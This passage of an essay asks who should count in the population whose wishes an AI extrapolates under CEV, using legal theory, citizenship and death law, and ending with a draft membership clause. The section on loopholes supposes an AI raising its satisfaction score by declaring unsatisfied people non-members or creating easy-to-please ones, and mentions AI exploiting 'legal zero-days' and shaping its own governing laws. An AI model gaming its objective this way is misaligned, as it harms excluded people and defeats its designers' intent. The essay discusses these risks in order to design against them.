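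Hart called the uncertainty "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann used it for stranger cases, such as a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. No rule settles whether it is still a cat, because nobody expected to need one. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that no set of rules can settle how a word applies in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all. According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture.

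The term "human being" has both problems. People have argued for centuries about whether an embryo is one, and a designer can settle that question by choosing an answer. A frozen patient who revived, or a mind running on a computer, would be more like Waismann's cat. Even a designer who decides every strange case anyone has thought of can miss others.

Courts decide unclear cases as they come up. In Hart's account, when the law doesn't settle a case, the judge has to choose by weighing the interests at stake, and the decision then guides later judges. An English court has held that the conjoined twins Jodie and Mary were two persons, so the next court to face such a case can start from that ruling. An AI carrying out CEV would also meet cases that its instructions didn't settle, but no higher court could overrule it. This is one of several differences that could make the legal precedents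 misleading.

### Law gets second chances

Kolt and colleagues count adaptability among law's strengths. Legislatures amend statutes and courts reinterpret them, so the target of an AI that followed the law would change as the law did. An extrapolation base might never be updated. Spain kept its test of "human form" for 122 years and then repealed it. If someone had written that test into an AI that remade the world once and for all, no later parliament could have removed it.

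One reply is that today's designers can learn from the corrections without repeating the mistakes. They already know, for example, the danger of defining members by appearance or letting officials apply a new reading of an admission rule to existing members. CEV also doesn't have to be final, since Yudkowsky wants later rounds to correct the first.

This reply only partly succeeds, because legal corrections have often depended on pressure from excluded people or outsiders. Wong Kim Ark went to court, and the Dominican congress acted after protests from abroad. Someone left out of a worldwide base might have no court to go to and no foreign government to protest on their behalf.

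Kolt and colleagues also worry that AI systems may come to shape the laws meant to govern them. An AI that interpreted its own membership rule in every round would do so from the start. A designer who relies on later correction therefore needs to appoint someone to argue for those the rule excludes, and a body outside the AI's control to hear the argument, before the AI does anything irreversible.

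### There is only one humanity

States can be selective about citizenship partly because most of the people they turn away are citizens of another country. When Italy refuses to recognize an emigrant's great-great-granddaughter in Buenos Aires as Italian, she is still Argentine, but someone excluded from the only extrapolation base has no other to apply to.

But law also has rules for people with nowhere else to go, and these are much less selective. States that follow the 1961 treaty presume that a foundling is one of their nationals. The US census counts people with no usual home wherever they are on Census Day. Neither rule requires the person to have earned a place. The objection is a good reason to borrow from rules like these and to avoid rules that assume other states exist, such as language tests, limits on citizenship by descent and a minister's opinion of who is "suitable".

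It also makes a wrongful exclusion worse than it would be for a state. Adding a million doubtful members to a base of eight billion would reduce everyone else's share by only about 0.01%, so inclusion is favoured as long as the doubtful group is small. This reasoning does not support admitting quadrillions of ants or an unlimited number of copied minds.

### An AI may sort the world differently

In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart observes that law depends on "a widely diffused capacity to recognize" particular things as examples of general terms. A legislator can write "vehicle" in a park rule because the park keeper will recognize a car as one. An AI might start with human categories and later replace them with others that predict the world better. Its goal would then be defined in terms that its new model of the world doesn't contain. Some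 AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, after a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc.

Suppose an AI comes to describe people as patterns of brain activity. A woman under deep anaesthesia shows little of her usual pattern, and a recording of her brain on an ordinary day shows much more. The AI might conclude that the recording is a better example of a human being than the woman.

Today's models offer some reassurance because they learn words from how people use them, which Caputo thinks lets them grasp much of what people mean. The "good for humanity" experiment gives his view some support. But a model's success at detecting harmful text is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would classify an anaesthetised patient after rebuilding its picture of the world.

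Examples can help to fix a meaning, but they can be misread. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to copy him. The boy can't tell whether he has to use the same hand or move at the same speed. Similarly, an AI with a list of accepted humans might pick out the wrong shared feature.

Caputo describes a method from the University of Washington that could make such mistakes less likely. Researchers take a case, change one feature at a time, and ask people to judge each version. In a case about an online service, they might change only the user's age. To clarify "human being", they could start with an ordinary woman and vary her age, her level of consciousness, or the material her brain is made of. People wouldn't need to agree on their reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that judges often accept the same outcome while disagreeing about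 the principle behind it. Likewise, a Catholic and an atheist can agree that a sleeping baby is a member.

A pointing definition offers further protection because if the AI identifies the members while it still uses human categories, it can keep track of them when its categories change. Astronomers could likewise still track Pluto after they stopped calling it a planet. But this doesn't help with people the AI hasn't found yet, because it would still need the concept to recognise them.

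### A reader that searches for loopholes

Legislators write most laws for humans, whose time and abilities are limited, and expect only partial enforcement. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems could exploit "legal zero-days", flaws in the law that nobody has noticed. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

For example, a badly designed AI might score itself by the percentage of members who get what they want. Suppose it has satisfied 90 of its 100 members. If it finds an argument that the other ten were never members, its score rises to 100%. If it instead creates and satisfies 100 new members who are easy to please, its score rises to 95%. Either would probably be easier than satisfying the other ten.

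Judges often deal with loopholes by reading a rule in light of its purpose. In 1868, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sheriff had not broken the law against obstructing the mail when he arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder, because applying the statute to that arrest would be absurd. Kolt and colleagues cite the decision and suggest that AI systems could adopt similar rules of interpretation. They also hope that an AI might accept law as a standard for its own conduct, and that AI systems could find loopholes in time for people to close them.

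All this assumes an AI that already aims to respect a rule's purpose. If it doesn't, no wording is likely to constrain a system much more capable than the people who wrote the rule. Careful drafting can still reduce what the AI gains by cheating. For example, if membership depends on a past date and nobody can lose their place, the AI can't improve its score by expelling people or creating new ones for the first round.

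The AI could still neglect to look for people whose wishes are hard to satisfy. Many countries deal with a similar problem in elections by having someone other than the candidates keep the electoral roll. A designer could give the search for members to a separate system that gains nothing from leaving anyone out.

### No vote can choose the first voters

Even with an obedient AI, someone has to choose the membership rule. The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy has no procedure for doing this. People can't vote on who belongs to the electorate until they know who may take part in that vote, and each further vote to settle that raises the same question. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great writers on democracy had almost entirely neglected the problem.

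The economist Joseph Schumpeter was willing to let each people define itself. Dahl objected that a small ruling group could then count only its own members as "the people" and call the result a democracy. A project team that extrapolated only its own members could defend that choice in the same way.

In 2007, Robert Goodin defended the principle of including everyone whose interests a decision affects, which doesn't require an earlier vote. But who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. Suppose a city must choose between a northern and a southern site for an airport. Only the villages near the chosen site will hear the planes, but nobody knows before the vote which site that will be. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Almost any group could decide to do something with distant effects, so he accepts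 that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

Sarah Song replied in 2012 that democracy depends on solidarity and equality among its members, and that a state can sustain both better than a population that changes with every decision. Her argument is persuasive about governments but has less force against a worldwide extrapolation base. A powerful AI could affect everyone, so the base's membership wouldn't have to change from one question to the next. The members also wouldn't have to run schools together or persuade one another to pay taxes.

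Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on whom she marries. Similarly, eight billion people might have wishes about what happens on North Sentinel Island without having any right to decide it. Deciding who is in the extrapolation base therefore doesn't settle which questions its members may decide for one another.

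Goodin's principle also extends beyond living humans, since an AI could affect animals and people not yet born. Baum gives the harder example of posthumans, descendants of humanity whom technology has changed into a different kind of being. If most humans would rather stay human, posthumans might come into existence only if the AI gives weight to their wishes in advance, so including them in the extrapolation base would help determine whether they ever exist. The base could not include every possible being, because there is no limit to how many there could be.

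The principle is a good argument for including everyone alive, because it applies whether or not they have the power to obstruct the project. But it gives no reason to include only them, so a designer who wants a narrower starting population must defend the limit on other grounds, such as the chance to admit more beings later.

### A draft membership clause

The clause below combines devices from the law on birth, death, citizenship and censuses. It is an illustration, not a finished proposal.

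1. Starting population: every human being who had been born and had not died at 12:00 UTC on a stated past date. "Human being" has the everyday meaning it had on that date, as shown by an attached list of decided cases.
2. Birth: a child already developing towards birth at that moment has a reserved place, which takes effect if the child is born alive. Humans conceived later join in the first round after their birth.
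3. Admission: in later rounds, members may admit other kinds of beings after hearing an advocate for them, and must give reasons for any refusal. Until then, the AI may not cause extreme suffering to any being that might be sentient. Copies of a member share that member's place.
4. Exit: nobody loses a place through a vote or a new reading of the clause. Members who die before the first result keep their places for that result.
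5. Default: any living human whom the other parts don't clearly cover is a member. A person counts as dead only if both their circulation and their whole brain have irreversibly stopped working.
6. Proof: any reliable evidence is acceptable, and whoever wants to exclude someone must prove the case. If the AI can't model a member, it reserves that member's share and uses it only for wishes that almost every human has.

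A baby born a week before the date is a member with a full share. A baby halfway through delivery at noon has a reserved place, so nobody needs to know the exact minute of birth. Working out what a baby would want with more knowledge and time to think is harder, because a newborn has few settled wishes and her later ones will depend on how she grows up. The AI might get different results if it modeled her childhood in a devout family in Lagos rather than with atheists in Oslo, so its choice of childhood could determine how the share the clause guarantees her is used.

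An uncontacted man on North Sentinel Island is a member too, even if no official knows he exists. The AI reserves his share until it can model him. Contact could kill him, and he might well object to close surveillance if anyone could ask him, so the clause also needs a rule on how the AI may gather information.

Extrapolation raises another problem for him because it supplies facts he lacks. If he knew about hospitals, cities and AI, he might no longer want outsiders to stay away. But that better-informed man would have lost the isolation that the real one may value, and the clause doesn't specify whose wishes the AI should follow.

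When two tests of death disagree about a patient, part 5 is more cautious than American law, under which either test is enough to declare death. A patient like Jahi McMath, on a ventilator with a beating heart, would be a member wherever she was. The rule would also include patients whose brains are beyond recovery, but very few. Doctors in the United States use the brain test to declare fewer than about 15,000 deaths a year. If those patients spent an average of two days on a ventilator after the diagnosis, about 80 would be in that condition at noon on the chosen date.

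The more serious risk is that someone would use the clause for another purpose. A family could cite it in court to argue that a hospital was removing organs from a living person. American judges have already extended the recognition of fetuses from one area of law to another, so the clause should state that it applies only to the extrapolation base.

An embryo in the womb at noon has a reserved place. If it is never born, the place lapses, and nobody has to decide whether it was a person. A frozen embryo has no reserved place because it isn't developing. If someone implants it years later, the child joins after birth, like anyone conceived after the date. The wording omits "womb" so that it also covers a fetus in an artificial one.

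But fertility clinics usually grow embryos in a dish for several days before transferring or freezing them, so some embryos would be developing at noon but about to be frozen. The list of decided cases would have to cover them. An embryo might also split into identical twins after noon, and then one reserved place would have to become two. A drafter can fix both problems without changing the basic rule.

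The clause fails more badly with an uploaded mind, a working simulation of a particular person's brain. Baum reports a proposal to give legal standing to any AI that can interact in complex ways, is conscious of itself and can pursue the good of a group. A faithful upload would probably pass this test, but so would every copy of it, so the test can't determine how many shares the upload and its copies should get.

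The sharing rule in part 3 was supposed to solve that. Suppose a member, Ana, has her brain scanned after the cut-off, and a rival steals the scan. He runs 999 copies and manipulates them until they want what he wants. If Ana and the copies divide her place equally, she keeps a thousandth of it and the copies get the rest. The rule stops people from gaining influence by copying themselves, but a rival can still take a member's influence by copying that member.

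Requiring Ana's consent would help only if the AI could tell her real consent from a forgery or from the consent of a manipulated copy. A safer rule for the first round would extrapolate each member from their mind as it was at the cut-off and give later copies no share. The stolen copies would then be useless. But if Ana's body died and she lived on as a program for decades, the AI would still be working from the woman she was before the scan. Whether the program should take over her place, get its own, or have none would be left to a later round, and the program could not vote on it.
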